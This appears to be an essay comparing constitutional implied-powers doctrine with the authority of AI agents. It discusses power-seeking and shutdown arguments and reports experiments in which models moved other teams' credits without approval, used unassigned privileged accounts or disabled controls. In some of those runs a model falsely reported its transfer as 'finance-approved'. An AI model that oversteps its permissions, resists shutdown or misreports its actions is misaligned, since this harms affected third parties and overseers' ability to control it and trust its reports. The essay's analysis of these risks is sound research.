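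Schwartz's example of a sensible means that was not customary is Abraham Lincoln's plan to have customs officers collect import duties from ships offshore after southern states had seceded. But Natelson's second rule also allows means that are reasonably necessary, and there was hardly any other way to collect the southern duties while the ports were under hostile control. The agency reading is therefore more flexible than a test that allows only ordinary means.

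Its defenders can also point out that, because the Constitution is difficult to amend, a reading that is too broad is as hard to correct as one that is too narrow. An owner can dismiss a steward who oversteps, but the people cannot easily take back a power that Congress has assumed.

John Mikhail has raised a more historical doubt. He has shown that people also used "necessary and proper" outside legal documents, and he regards James Wilson, who wanted a strong national government, as the clause's main author. Calabresi and colleagues reply that the phrase's meaning depends on how readers would have understood it in a document listing an agent's powers. This seems right, and agency law is good evidence that the clause set some limit, but weaker evidence of where that limit lies. The private rules were a way of working out what the person granting the power probably wanted, and people who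 set up a government to fight wars probably wanted it to have more freedom than the manager of a mine.

### How people used the word "necessary"

Calabresi and colleagues tested Hamilton and Marshall's claim that "necessary" often meant only useful or convenient. They first checked dictionaries. Johnson's, the most influential of the period, gives "needful; indispensably requisite" as its first definition, and the others they checked are similar. They also searched five large collections of texts, because Johnson took his examples mostly from poets, philosophers and other prominent writers. Two collections covered American writing in general, one from 1760 to 1799 and the other from 1810. The others were Google Books, Supreme Court opinions and British parliamentary debates.

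Their first search compared neighbouring words, on the theory that words with similar meanings appear near the same words. They listed roughly the twenty most common words found within three words of "necessary". They did the same for "needful" and "requisite", the synonyms that Maryland's side had used, and for "useful" and "convenient", which Marshall had used. In texts from 1760 to 1789, the words listed for both "necessary" and "requisite" included "absolutely", "indispensably", "defence" and "supplies". The lists for "necessary" and "useful" shared only "render" and "rendered".

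The second search tested Marshall's remark that necessity comes in degrees. The authors counted how often "more", "most" or "very" came directly before each word, and averaged the results across the collections:

| Word | 1760–1789 | 1790–1819 | 1820–1849 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "necessary" | 1.73% | 1.76% | 1.37% |
| "needful" and "requisite" | 1.66% | 3.07% | 2.15% |
| "convenient" and "useful" | 19.90% | 17.85% | 19.88% |

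Finally, they read twelve passages containing the whole phrase "necessary and proper". Six were American and older than the Constitution, and six came from Parliament between 1803 and 1819. They thought only one, from a sermon, might support a loose meaning.

This study makes it hard to maintain that "necessary" was an everyday word for "convenient". It is less clear whether the word had degrees. Writers often put "absolutely" or "indispensably" in front of it, which fits Marshall's view that the word alone was weaker. The authors answer that someone who says two things are "absolutely equal" does not imply that they could be less than equal. That is true of "equal", but "highly" also often appeared next to "necessary", and they admit that this counts against them. They also left out "essential", Marshall's third synonym, because its meaning was too close to Maryland's words, so they tested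 only the looser part of his claim.

The twelve passages are also less one-sided than the authors suggest. In one, from 1778, George Washington tells a brigadier that Lord Stirling will be the better judge of "the necessary and proper dispositions to be made". There is usually more than one sensible way to position troops, so Washington probably did not mean the only possible arrangement, and "appropriate" would fit his sentence quite well.

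The authors do not adopt Jefferson's strict meaning of "necessary" because the word was used more loosely in agency law, though they think ordinary usage alone would favour his reading. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that the fish go with a pond because they are so "necessary to the well-being" of the property, although a pond can exist without fish. A merchant's agent could sell on credit if agents in that trade usually did. The authors therefore lean towards the standard in Madison's 1819 letter to Spencer Roane, a "definite connection between means and ends". They tentatively suggest putting it in modern terms by asking whether a law is congruent and proportional to the power it serves, a test the Supreme Court already uses for laws enforcing the Fourteenth Amendment. They do not claim to have found the clause's correct meaning.

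Calabresi and Lawson then applied the test to leading cases, leaving the rest of the law unchanged. Most came out the same way, including *McCulloch* and the Atlanta motel case, but *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942) came out differently. The government had told a farmer to grow no more than 11.1 acres of wheat, and it charged him a penalty of $117.11 when he sowed 23. The Supreme Court upheld the penalty even for wheat he used on his own farm, because a farmer who grows his own wheat does not buy it. Calabresi and Lawson object that Congress could regulate home cooking on the same theory, since it competes with restaurants.

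A "definite connection" is about how closely a means fits its end. The paper sets aside Madison's other question, whether a power can be too important to be implied, however closely it fits.

### Taking land and requiring insurance

Law professor William Baude revived that question in a 2013 article about eminent domain, the power to take private property for public use in return for payment. The Constitution does not list this power, and the usual view is that Congress has it as a means of building things like forts and post offices. Reinstein quotes Baude's reply that some powers are "so great, so important, or so substantive" that nobody should assume they are granted by implication, even if they would be useful.

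Baude's best example is the power to tax. Everything Congress does costs money, so if it automatically had every useful power, it could have taxed without a clause saying so. The drafters listed taxation anyway, and he thinks its importance is the only good explanation. He also argues that before the Civil War the federal government relied on the states when it needed to take land within their borders, and that politicians and judges repeatedly denied it could take the land itself. Another scholar, Christian Burset, disputes this history. The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when the government takes property, but that doesn't necessarily imply a federal power to take land within the states. Congress has general authority over the capital and the territories, so the amendment would have had a use there even if Baude is right about the states.

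The argument from taxes is weaker than it looks, because the drafters had other reasons to list a power. The old Congress could not tax, so they would have wanted to make clear that the new one could. Listing a power also let them attach conditions, such as the rule that duties must be uniform throughout the country. Reinstein adds that some entries settle which branch holds a power. These reasons do not refute Baude, but they can explain the list without his rule.

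Roberts applied the rule in *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012). The Affordable Care Act of 2010 stopped insurers from turning away people who were already ill. Healthy people could then have waited until they fell ill to buy insurance, which would have driven up premiums for everyone else. The act therefore required most people to have insurance or pay a penalty. The government defended this mandate partly as a necessary and proper way of making the act's rules for insurers work.

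According to Reinstein, Roberts did not dispute that the mandate was necessary but denied that it was proper. Earlier cases, Roberts wrote, had involved authority "derivative of, and in service to, a granted power". The mandate would instead let Congress "create the necessary predicate" for using its power over commerce, by pulling in people who had stayed out of the market. He considered that a great power, which the Constitution would have had to grant expressly. Reinstein compares this argument to Madison's complaint that a power to borrow does not include a power to create lenders.

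The mandate still survived because Roberts and four other justices upheld the penalty as a tax. The Constitution expressly grants the power to tax, so it didn't matter how important that power was. Roberts wrote only for himself about the Necessary and Proper Clause, though the four dissenters also thought the mandate exceeded the commerce power. Reinstein found that, as of 2016, the Supreme Court itself had never struck down a law for relying on a power too great to be implied.

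Roberts used the rule again a year later, in *United States v. Kebodeaux* (2013). A court martial had convicted a serviceman of a sex offence, and federal law required him to register as a sex offender after he left the military. Roberts denied that Congress had an implied power to protect the public in general, which he thought far too great a power to imply. But he agreed that Congress could require registration as part of its power to regulate the armed forces, because this was a much smaller claim. So he measured the importance of a power by the breadth of the principle needed to justify it, and not by the burden on the person affected. Madison had never said which of these he meant. Roberts's version explains his vote on the insurance mandate, because a principle that allows Congress to make people buy insurance might also allow it to make them buy other things.

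### The babysitter and the tariffs

Judges also have to decide whether a statute gives the president an important power that it does not mention. The question is then what Congress has granted the executive, and the Necessary and Proper Clause does not settle it. Under the Supreme Court's major questions doctrine, officials who claim an extraordinary power must point to clear authority from Congress. In *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), for example, the Court held that a power to "waive or modify" the rules for student aid in an emergency did not let the education secretary cancel $430 billion of student debt.

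Justice Amy Coney Barrett explained her vote in that case with a story about a babysitter. A parent going away for the weekend hands the babysitter a credit card and tells her to make sure the children have fun. The babysitter takes them to an amusement park in another town, where they stay overnight in a hotel. Barrett thought the instruction might cover the trip if taken literally, but that no sensible person would understand it that way. The instruction allows a visit to the cinema or an ice cream parlour, but a parent willing to pay for a long trip would have said so more clearly.

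Barrett added that the answer could change if, for example, the parent had left tickets to the park on the counter, or the babysitter was a grandparent who had taken the children on such trips before. Importance is therefore a clue to what the parent meant, which is a more flexible rule than the one for stewards, who needed explicit authority to sell land.

The US Supreme Court considered a much larger claim in *Learning Resources*. A 1977 law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, lets the president "regulate" the "importation" of foreign goods after declaring an emergency over a foreign threat. In 2025 President Donald Trump declared emergencies over illegal drugs and trade deficits, then put a 25 percent tariff on most goods from Canada and Mexico and at least 10 percent on goods from all trading partners. On 20 February 2026 the Court held 6–3 that the act does not authorise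 tariffs.

All six justices in the majority joined the part of Roberts's opinion that examined the act's wording. The act uses nine verbs for what the president may do, including "block" and "prohibit", but never mentions tariffs or duties. Many laws let officials regulate something, but the government could not name one in which the power to regulate included the power to tax. The Securities and Exchange Commission, for instance, may regulate trading in securities but may not tax it. The act also lets the president regulate exports, which the Constitution forbids the government to tax.

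The government answered that the president could ban an import completely under the act, so he could surely take the milder step of taxing it. Roberts replied that a tariff differs in kind from a ban because it raises revenue. That is a good answer, because a caretaker who may turn visitors away from a house may not therefore charge them admission. The government had better evidence in a 1975 decision in which an appeals court read the same words in an older law to allow President Richard Nixon's temporary import surcharge. Congress reused the words two years later. The majority thought that a single decision by a specialised court, which had expressly limited its ruling, had not settled what they meant.

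The majority split over whether the importance of tariffs mattered. Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett relied on the major questions doctrine. They noted that no president had used the act to impose tariffs in its half century, and that Congress normally sets limits when it hands over this power, such as a maximum of 15 percent for 150 days. Justices Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought ordinary interpretation was enough, so no majority endorsed a special rule for important powers. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, dissented and argued that the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs. Thomas also wrote a separate dissent, and Gorsuch describes him as believing that Congress may hand most of its powers to the president without limit.

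Gorsuch and Barrett also disagreed about where the doctrine comes from. Gorsuch doubted that common sense explains it, and traced it to Congress's exclusive power to make laws and to older cases about agents and corporations. In a 1786 case, Parliament had let a company of knife-makers regulate its members. The company passed a bylaw allowing searches, then seized some badly made forks. The court ruled against the company because the power to confiscate goods was extraordinary and Parliament had not expressly granted it.

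The decision does not limit what Congress may do. The government had cited early writers who treated tariffs as a way of regulating commerce under the Constitution. Roberts answered that the issue was whether Congress had given the president that means of regulating commerce, not whether tariffs can ever be one. A narrow reading of a statute is also easier to correct than a narrow reading of the Constitution. Congress can give the president a tariff power by passing an ordinary law, but only an amendment can give Congress a power that the Constitution is read to withhold. If a court wrongly finds a tariff power in an old law, a president can veto any attempt to take it back, as Gorsuch stressed.

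Natelson (2026), in *Justice Gorsuch's Take on the Major Questions Doctrine*, agrees with Gorsuch about agency law. He describes the doctrine as the counterpart of the steward's rule, since an extraordinary power cannot be incidental and must be express. Yet he thinks the Court misread the act. He writes that in the disputes before the Revolution, Americans classed duties meant both to control trade and to raise money as regulations of commerce. An express power to regulate imports would then cover such tariffs, however important they were. He would have struck down that part of the act instead, because he does not see how Congress could constitutionally delegate so much power. His disagreement with Gorsuch shows that a reader has to settle what the express words cover before asking whether a power is too important to imply.

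### Whether "great" has a measure

Schwartz objects that nobody can say which powers are great. If the power to create a national bank was not too important to imply, he sees no reason why the power to require insurance should be. If that requirement was too great an intrusion on liberty, then prison for possessing marijuana should be as well. A military draft would also fail, because Congress has no express power to conscript anyone. Schwartz concludes that the rule works like a "constitutional sniper", leaving most laws alone and occasionally striking one down. The history of the bank supports him. Madison thought the power to create it was too important to imply, while Natelson believes Marshall applied much the same rule and reached the opposite conclusion.

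The best answer is that the steward's rule was comparative. An unlisted power had to be less important than the listed power it served, but it could still be great in itself. The power to draft soldiers is enormous, but it is one way of raising armies, which the Constitution lets Congress do. A prison sentence for possessing marijuana is severe, but the power to impose it is small beside the power to ban a national trade in drugs. The insurance mandate is still a hard case. It was a modest part of regulating a huge industry if one looks at what the act did, but Roberts looked at the principle behind it and saw a new power to make people buy things. Comparing powers therefore reduces the disagreement without ending it. Baude accepts that his rule is vague, and Reinstein notes that other limits on federal power, such as the line between commercial and non-commercial activity, are also hard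 to apply.

Schwartz also objects that the rule blocks large powers but allows small ones, which can intrude just as much on the states. At New York's ratifying convention, Melancton Smith feared that state legislatures would be left to make laws only about minor matters such as "the height of your fences" and the repair of roads.

But Madison also asked how closely a power was tied to a listed one, and a federal rule on the height of garden fences would fail that test however minor it was. This answers the objection for laws that have little to do with a listed power, but not for hundreds of minor laws that are each closely tied to one. Together, those laws could displace much state law, and a judge who applied Madison's rule to them one at a time would have to approve them all.

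## Whether an AI's permitted ends would license any useful means

Someone who gives an AI agent a task has the same problem as the drafters of the Constitution, because nobody can write down every step in advance. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, takes the case of a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The instruction does not say which platforms the agent may use, whether it may hire others or when it should report back. An agent's mandate consists of the goals, limits and duration that its principal has set. From even a modest mandate, someone could argue for almost unlimited power:

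1. No mandate can list every means of carrying it out.
2. A mandate must therefore allow some means that it does not mention.
3. It allows every means that is plainly adapted to its end.
4. Money, access to computer systems and continued operation help with almost any end.
5. So even a narrow mandate allows an agent to gather money, access and the ability to keep running.

The first two premises are hard to deny, and even Jefferson accepted that some means are implied. The third is Marshall's rule without its exceptions. There is also a gap between the third premise and the fourth. The argument works only if helping with an end is the same as being plainly adapted to it, and something can help without being plainly adapted.

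### Why the same means serve most goals

The fourth premise rests on an idea AI researchers call instrumental convergence, which is that agents with very different final goals would find many of the same means useful. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued for it in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it its usual form in 2012. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro used the example of a robot whose goal is to play good chess. Since "being turned off means that you play no chess", the robot has a reason to stay on. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a post on his website, adds that the robot needs computing power to run its algorithms and could use money for chess books and tutors. Nobody gave the robot the goals of surviving or acquiring money, but they follow from its goal of playing chess, much as Madison thought a monopoly would follow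 from the power to borrow.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; final version 2021) tried to formalize the idea mathematically. The paper recounts a story by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in which an agent that has to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical conjecture, turns the whole planet into computers to do it.

Their model is much simpler. An agent moves among a finite number of situations, called states. A reward function gives each state a number, and the agent always acts so as to collect the most reward over time. They defined the power of a state as how well the agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

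Power(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

The agent's current state is s, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight given to later rewards. V* is the most reward the agent can collect starting from s, R(s) is the reward for already being there, and E is the average over reward functions. The fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A state the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one random draw. If the agent can either stay where it is or settle in one other state, the power is 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

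The main result concerns what is best under "most" reward functions. If shutting down is best under one reward function, swapping the reward for being off with the reward for a state the agent can settle in only by staying on makes staying on best instead. Every arrangement of the rewards that favours shutdown therefore has a partner that favours staying on, so at least half of the arrangements favour staying on. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and one of his co-authors, Prasad Tadepalli, raised this to at least three quarters for one small example, where the agent can settle in the off state or in any of three others. If the four rewards are all different, shuffling them at random makes off the best state only a quarter of the time.

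The proof assumes that the agent acts optimally, which trained systems rarely do in complicated settings. The shutdown result also assumes that the agent cares only about its average reward in the very long run and can never leave the off state. Turner and colleagues expected their conclusions to hold more widely. But they only conjectured that such agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, which is the step that matters most for a mandate.

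### Whether agents pursue what would be useful

An agent may refuse to use a means that would serve its goals. Thorstad (2026) writes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that money would help with many of his goals, but that he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He therefore separates the claim that power would help with many goals from the claim that many agents will pursue it. The further claim that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity needs still more support.

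Thorstad also doubts that counting reward functions predicts much. He imagines replacing the off state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep. Once there, the agent can never return. If Dreamland is large enough, it offers more options than staying at work, so by the theorem's method most reward functions would favour going there. If agents really would go, developers have an easy way to make them harmless. But a clever agent might see that Dreamland is much the same as being off and stay at work, in which case the number of options is a poor guide to what agents do. Thorstad sympathises with the second answer, and he is probably right. One could also rearrange Thorstad's values so that he would rather rob an old woman than help her across the street, but that does not make him likely to rob her.

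His evidence about present systems is weaker. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to suppose it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, and it answered no, with sensible moral reasons. But recognising a terrible plan that someone has described is easier than avoiding a bad step halfway through a long task, when nobody has asked about it.

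J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to test the idea in *Instrumental Convergence?*. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises his result as showing that randomly selected desires bias an agent towards particular choices but do not guarantee them. The same paper replies that self-preservation does not depend on such statistics, because stopping an agent early leaves any goal that takes time less fully achieved. This is a good reply, but it applies only until the goal ends, which matters for mandates. A goal that ends on Sunday night gives an agent no reason to keep running on Monday. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) adds that the usefulness of self-preservation does little to show that shutting down agents will be catastrophically difficult, unless one can defend strong further premises.

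In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the fourth premise. He treats an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of probabilities of outcomes. If one choice keeps open every option that another does, and more, an agent with unknown goals is more likely to take it. Survival usually keeps more options open in this way, because an agent that survives can still choose to do nothing.

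But Tarsney also proves that no ranking of this kind can cover every pair of choices. In his proof, applied to three possible outcomes, one choice lets an agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other two equally likely. Another lets it raise any one outcome to a 60 percent chance, with 20 percent for each of the others. An agent that only wants to avoid one outcome should rule it out, but an agent that only wants one outcome should take the 60 percent chance, because ruling out another outcome would give it only 50 percent. Neither choice therefore gives an agent more power for every goal. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence predicts most about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. It may predict little about agents in a world of strong rivals, where seeking power requires risk and sacrifice.

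*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models in more ordinary settings, using seven computer tasks that each had an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one task, the agent could cover a budget shortfall by moving another team's credits without approval. In others, it could submit a job from a more powerful account it hadn't been assigned, or disable the controls that were about to end a training run.

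The agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 percent, including some runs in which the rules permitted it. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. When the researchers blocked the official procedure, the number rose from 4 in 210 runs to 37 in 210. Telling the agents that success was critical made no difference. When the rules permitted the shortcut, agents took it less often if it was useless for the task, so they probably took it partly because it was useful. The tasks were short and nobody was really harmed, so the rates are weak evidence of how often this would happen at work.

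Training a model to reach goals could also make it more inclined to use such means. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, tested this on OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small model whose developers released copies from many stages of its training. They gave 16 of them the same 76 prompts, on subjects such as evading shutdown and hiding unwanted behaviour, and had another model judge the answers. Before the model was rewarded for correct answers in fields such as mathematics, 25 percent of its responses contained power-seeking or deceptive reasoning. The figure rose to 46 percent early in that stage of training but ended at 12 percent. A second judge agreed with the first on only 55 percent of the answers near the peak, compared with 88 percent at the end, so the final fall is more reliable than the height of the peak. The study measured only what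 the model wrote and did not test how it would act with real tools.

These findings make it less likely that every capable agent will seize as much power as it can. They do not refute the argument about mandates, which needs only the weaker claim that power would help. Whether an agent is permitted to use a means is a separate question from whether it will, just as Hamilton's wish for a bank did not make the bank constitutional. Thorstad's example of robbing a bank shows what the argument is missing. The stolen money would serve his goals well, but he rejects robbery for reasons unrelated to its usefulness.

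### Which of Marshall's limits would catch it

Marshall's rule also allows for such reasons. It excludes means that the Constitution prohibits and laws that use a granted power as a pretext. He wrote that some powers are too great and independent to be implied.

A prohibition is the clearest of these limits, if somebody has written one. A spending limit of $2,000 rules out a $50,000 purchase, however useful. But an owner who cannot list every useful means cannot list every harmful one either. Most people would think to set a budget, but few would think to forbid an agent from copying itself onto a supplier's computers. Marshall also required means to be consistent with the "spirit" of the Constitution, and a similar rule could fill some of these gaps by having an AI agent avoid what its owner would obviously object to. This is sensible, but the agent would have to judge the limits of its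 own authority, often in the middle of a task that those limits make harder.

The pretext rule would catch an agent that used its task as cover for another goal, but not one that sincerely gathered power for the task, just as it would not have caught Madison's tobacco monopoly. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues reviewed their 86 cases and found that in 83 the agent had taken a shortcut aimed at the assigned task. In a few runs the agent then gave a false account of what it had done. One Gemini model, for example, described an unauthorised transfer of credits as "finance-approved". Such false reports are a serious fault, but they concern the means, so a rule about hidden ends does not cover them.

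The exclusion of great and independent powers is much more useful here. The fourth premise is that money, access and continued operation help with almost any end. An agent that acquires them for one task could use them for many others. For example, administrator rights obtained to repair a website may also give access to the payroll. Randolph, in his reply to Madison, had suggested judging an implied power by whether Congress could use it apart from the power it was meant to serve. By that standard, the more widely useful a means is, the stronger the case for requiring express permission. The fourth premise is therefore a reason to doubt the third, at least for large amounts of money or access.

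The amount matters because a ban on everything widely useful would stop an agent from working at all. Every agent needs some computing time, for example, and computing time helps with nearly every goal. An agent that rents one server for two days and then gives it up can do very little more afterwards than it could before, while an agent that keeps a thousand servers with no end date can do a great deal more.

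Schwartz had complained that nobody can say which powers are great, and Tarsney's work gives a partial answer. If an administrator's account can do everything an ordinary account can do and more, it is clearly the greater power. But access to the payroll and $50,000 in cash are useful for different things, and which is greater may depend on what one wants to do. A rule about great powers can therefore settle some cases clearly but must leave others to judgment.

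The rule also works poorly when power builds up gradually. An agent could make a hundred small purchases, each closely tied to its task, and end up with as much as one large purchase would have given it. An owner can limit the total, but this is easier for money than for access, because there is no agreed way to add up the access that different passwords give.

### How an agent differs from Congress

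Marshall allowed Congress to create one of the most powerful institutions in the country, but his rule depended partly on who was choosing the means, so an AI agent isn't necessarily entitled to similar freedom. He let an elected legislature decide how necessary a means was. The House debated the first bank in public, voters could remove the members who supported it, and Congress let the charter lapse twenty years later. Opponents could also go to court, as Maryland's case shows.

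An AI agent has none of these checks unless somebody builds them. It may take hundreds of steps before a person reviews any of them. Kolt argues that incentives, monitoring and enforcement, the usual ways of controlling human agents, might not work for systems that operate at superhuman speed and scale and make decisions people cannot interpret. Nobody elects the agent, and anyone it harms has to find a person or company to hold responsible.

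An agent's mistakes can also harm people who had no part in its instructions. Marshall distrusted Maryland's tax on the bank because most of the people the tax affected had no vote in Maryland. A team whose work an agent interrupts is in much the same position. All of this favours a narrower rule for agents than for Congress.

A narrow rule also causes fewer problems for an agent than for Congress. Congress can ask the people whether they meant to allow a bank only by proposing an amendment, but an agent can often message its owner. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, argues that a useful assistant has to decide whether to act, ask, monitor, defer or deliberately do nothing. If asking takes a minute, the agent has little reason to rely on a doubtful inference. Marshall's argument that a constitution must "endure for ages to come" is also much weaker when applied to instructions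 that last a weekend.

There is a little evidence that agents take the shortcut less often when they have another option. In a small follow-up, Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues again blocked the official procedure, and two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. When the models had an approved way to report that they were stuck, they took it in 4 of 18. Simply reminding them of the policy worked equally well, so the option to report may not have caused the drop.

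Asking has drawbacks too. An agent that asks about every small step saves its owner no work. If something breaks while the owner is asleep, an agent that waits for a reply could let the whole task fail, which is the kind of harm Marshall wanted to avoid. The owner can reduce this risk by naming someone else to call, or by saying beforehand what the agent may do if nobody answers.

An agent's authority is also easier to withdraw than a power granted to Congress. Ferreira distinguishes revoking a mandate, which ends the agent's authority to act for someone, from shutting the agent down, which stops it from running. Different people can hold these powers, as when a customer gives the instructions and a vendor runs the system, so an agent may still be running after the customer revokes its mandate. Continuing the task might still help achieve the original goal, but that goal is no longer a permitted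 end from which to infer any means.

### A website during a weekend sale

Suppose that on Friday the owner of an online shop tells an AI agent to keep the shop's website running until a sale ends at midnight on Sunday, and to spend no more than $2,000. The agent has an ordinary account that can restart the shop's servers and rent more. The shop's forecasting team runs its work on the same servers. The owner does not mention administrator rights or the forecasting team. On Saturday traffic surges and the site begins to fail.

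The table gives the probable answer under each test. It uses the practical reading of Jefferson's test, under which a means is necessary if the site would be nearly useless without it.

| Means | Jefferson | Randolph | Madison | Hamilton | Marshall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restarting a server | Yes, if the site would otherwise fail | Yes, a normal part of running a site | Yes, minor and direct | Yes | Yes |
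| Renting servers within the budget | Yes, if the site would otherwise fail | Yes, a normal part of running a site | Yes, the budget keeps it minor | Yes | Yes |
| Renting servers for $50,000 | No, over the limit | No, over the limit | No, over the limit | No, over the limit | No, over the limit |
| Granting itself administrator rights | Only if nothing else would save the site | Probably not, since it reaches beyond the website | No, too important to infer | Probably, if it would clearly help | Probably not, if it counts as an independent power |
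| Stopping the forecasting team's job | Only if nothing else would save the site | No, not part of running a website | Probably not, unless the job is trivial | Perhaps, but with no presumption in its favour | Doubtful, since it is direct but may offend the "spirit" |
| Continuing to run after the sale | No, the task is over | No, the task is over | No, the task is over | No, the task is over | No, the task is over |

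The tests give the same answer about the $50,000 bill and about Monday because the owner set a spending limit and an end date. Without the spending limit, they would give different answers about the bill. Jefferson would allow only what the site could not do without, and Madison would think the power to spend $50,000 too great to infer from a weekend errand. Hamilton would ask whether the servers had an obvious relation to the sale, which they might. Marshall would require them to be plainly adapted to the sale, but he told judges not to examine how necessary a suitable means was. If the agent received the same deference as Congress, it could decide for itself how necessary the servers were.

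The end date needs a little flexibility. The agent may have to run for a few minutes after midnight to cancel the rented servers, and even Randolph could call that a detail of the task. But staying on to prepare for the next sale would make the agent's own operation a new end.

Hamilton's answer on administrator rights is the most open to challenge in the table. An agent that raises its own permissions is arguably changing its mandate instead of carrying it out, and Congress may not amend the Constitution by itself to make its work easier. Hamilton could accept that objection without giving up his test. Even if the computer system lets an ordinary account promote itself, the agent still needs permission to do it.

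Jefferson's test is the strictest in ordinary conditions but permits much more in an emergency. Once every other remedy has failed, taking administrator rights or stopping the forecasting job becomes indispensable, and the test allows it. Madison's test would usually still rule out these steps, because the power is just as important as it was before. The difference matters in practice because blocking the official procedure increased the use of shortcuts the most in the experiments by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues.

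In one task, the model GLM-5.1 was 500 credits short after trying the safe options. It took the credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would sort out the transfer later. GPT-5.5, facing the same obstacle, reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. If no rule had forbidden the transfer, Jefferson's test could have supported it. The shop might lose some sales on Saturday night if its AI acted as GPT-5.5 did, but the owner could still grant the missing permission in a single reply.

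## How agency law and developers' rules limit an AI agent's means

American law has a rule for steps that a principal never mentioned. The American Law Institute, an organisation of judges, lawyers and professors, published the current version in 2006 in the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of the law on acting for others. The Restatement is not a statute, but courts often follow it. The institute wrote it for people, and scholars disagree about how much of it can govern software. AI companies have written their own rules for incomplete instructions, and engineers can build systems that let an agent take only the actions someone has listed.

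### Acts "necessary or incidental" to an objective

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency as the relationship that arises when one person agrees to act on another's behalf and under that person's control. Section 2.02, as quoted in Open Casebook's free textbook chapter *Agency* (2025), authorizes the agent to do whatever the principal's words or conduct designate or imply, as well as "acts necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives".

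All of this depends on what the agent reasonably understands when deciding how to act. If the agent knows what the principal meant, that meaning counts. Otherwise, the instruction means what a reasonable person in the agent's position would take it to mean in context, given the agent's duties to the principal.

A driver taking a package across the country, for example, may buy fuel on the sender's behalf but may not sell a house. The textbook also discusses whether an instruction to repair a car's brakes would cover opening a laboratory to develop new braking technology. A laboratory might well lead to better brakes, but a reasonable mechanic would not think the customer had asked for one.

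Authority to sign contracts is harder to judge. In another of the textbook's examples, Paul hires Adam to buy some first editions of gaming books, so Adam may sign a purchase agreement. But the seller, an enemy of Paul's from school, has added a clause that sends any claim over bullying in their school days to arbitration. Adam has no authority to accept that clause. In a similar real case from 2018, a court held that a tax and estate-planning lawyer had no authority to sign an arbitration agreement in a client's hospital admission form.

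The American Law Institute's *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (2018) describes a case in which roofers ordered and opened packages of shingles with contract terms printed on the outside. The court held that those terms bound the homeowners, because the roofers' authority to buy and install shingles included authority to accept the terms of the sale. An AI agent that clicks "I agree" while shopping raises the same question of whether the terms bind its user, and the answer may depend on whether they concern the purchase or something else.

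The Restatement does not refer to the bank dispute, but its section 2.02 is probably closest to Randolph's test, which allowed the natural details of a power. A federal court in Texas came even closer to Randolph's language in 1999, when it wrote that express authority comes with authority to do "all things proper, usual, and necessary" to use it. A recruiter who could hire workers for a remote chicken-processing plant could therefore also arrange their housing and transport.

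The rule is looser than Jefferson's. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) imagine an employer who, at three in the afternoon, hands an assistant a document that must reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The employer then picks up the phone before the assistant can ask anything. The assistant sends the document by FedEx for $150, although UPS would have charged $100 and the Postal Service $75. Desai and Riedl think the assistant probably had authority, because the matter was urgent and the employer had said nothing about price. Jefferson's test, read literally, would rule out all three services, since the assistant could have used another. The case would be harder if the assistant knew that the cheaper services were just as reliable, because the extra money would then have achieved nothing.

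Section 2.02 is broader than Randolph's view in one respect, because it allows acts that help to achieve the principal's objectives as well as acts that carry out the instruction. Peter Porter had accused the first bank's supporters of confusing these two kinds of act.

But the objectives are the principal's, and a principal normally has more than one. The owner of the online shop wants the website to stay up during the weekend sale, and presumably also wants the forecasting team to finish its work. Stopping the team's job would serve the first objective but harm the second, so a reasonable employee would not assume permission to do it. The argument that a narrow task licenses any useful means depends on the assigned task being the only thing the principal cares about, and agency law does not make that assumption.

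### Asking, stopping and appointing others

The Restatement's comments also cover how an agent should deal with doubt. Kolt explains that agents have to infer what the principal wants done and sometimes have a duty to ask. He discusses a proposal to build something similar into software by training agents to be uncertain about their principals' goals. Such an agent has a reason to ask, because the answer could change which action is best, whereas an agent that treats its written goal as complete gains nothing by asking about it.

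Under the Restatement, an agent's authority can also end early, when circumstances change so much that the agent should conclude the principal would no longer agree. If the online shop sold its entire stock on Saturday afternoon, the agent should not keep renting servers until midnight on Sunday just because the instruction gave that time.

A stricter rule applies to subagents. An agent normally may not appoint one to do part of its work, but Kolt describes two exceptions. An agent may appoint a subagent if it reasonably believes, from something the principal said or did, that the principal consents. It may also do so in an emergency, when it cannot reach the principal and has to act to protect the principal's interests.

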